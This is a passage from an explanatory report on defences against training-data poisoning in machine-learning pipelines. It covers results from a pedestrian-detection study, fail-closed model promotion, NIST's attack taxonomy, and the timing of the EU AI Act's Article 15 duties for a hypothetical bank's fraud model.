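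Zhang and colleagues tested part of their framework on pedestrian-detection software. With 10% of the training labels open to poisoning, the defences lowered the average miss rate from 21.7% to 12.8%. On clean data, they raised it from 9.9% to 11.4%. The defences tested were changes to the training method, such as mixing parts of different images. The results do not measure how well the signed records, double approval, staged release or rollback would work.

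Some frameworks also require promotion to fail closed, meaning the pipeline blocks a challenger if evidence is missing. This prevents a broken test from letting an unchecked model through, but an attacker who can make a test fail could use the same rule to keep an old champion in service. In their review, Nirujan and colleagues describe a proposal by Butt and colleagues (2026) that checks evidence from data preparation through to operation. The review finds that few of the mechanisms it covers have had long-term tests in production.

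NIST's taxonomy gives operators a common vocabulary for attacks and lists possible defences. It is voluntary guidance and does not set conditions that a model must meet before release.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems that continue to learn after release to reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence future inputs, and to address any such feedback loops. Where appropriate, all high-risk systems must also include measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. The article does not prescribe a particular method, such as a golden dataset or a dark launch.

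These duties do not apply yet. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in The National Law Review, an amendment moved the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products already subject to EU safety law. The list includes credit scoring but exempts systems for detecting financial fraud, so Article 15 would probably not apply to the hypothetical bank's model.
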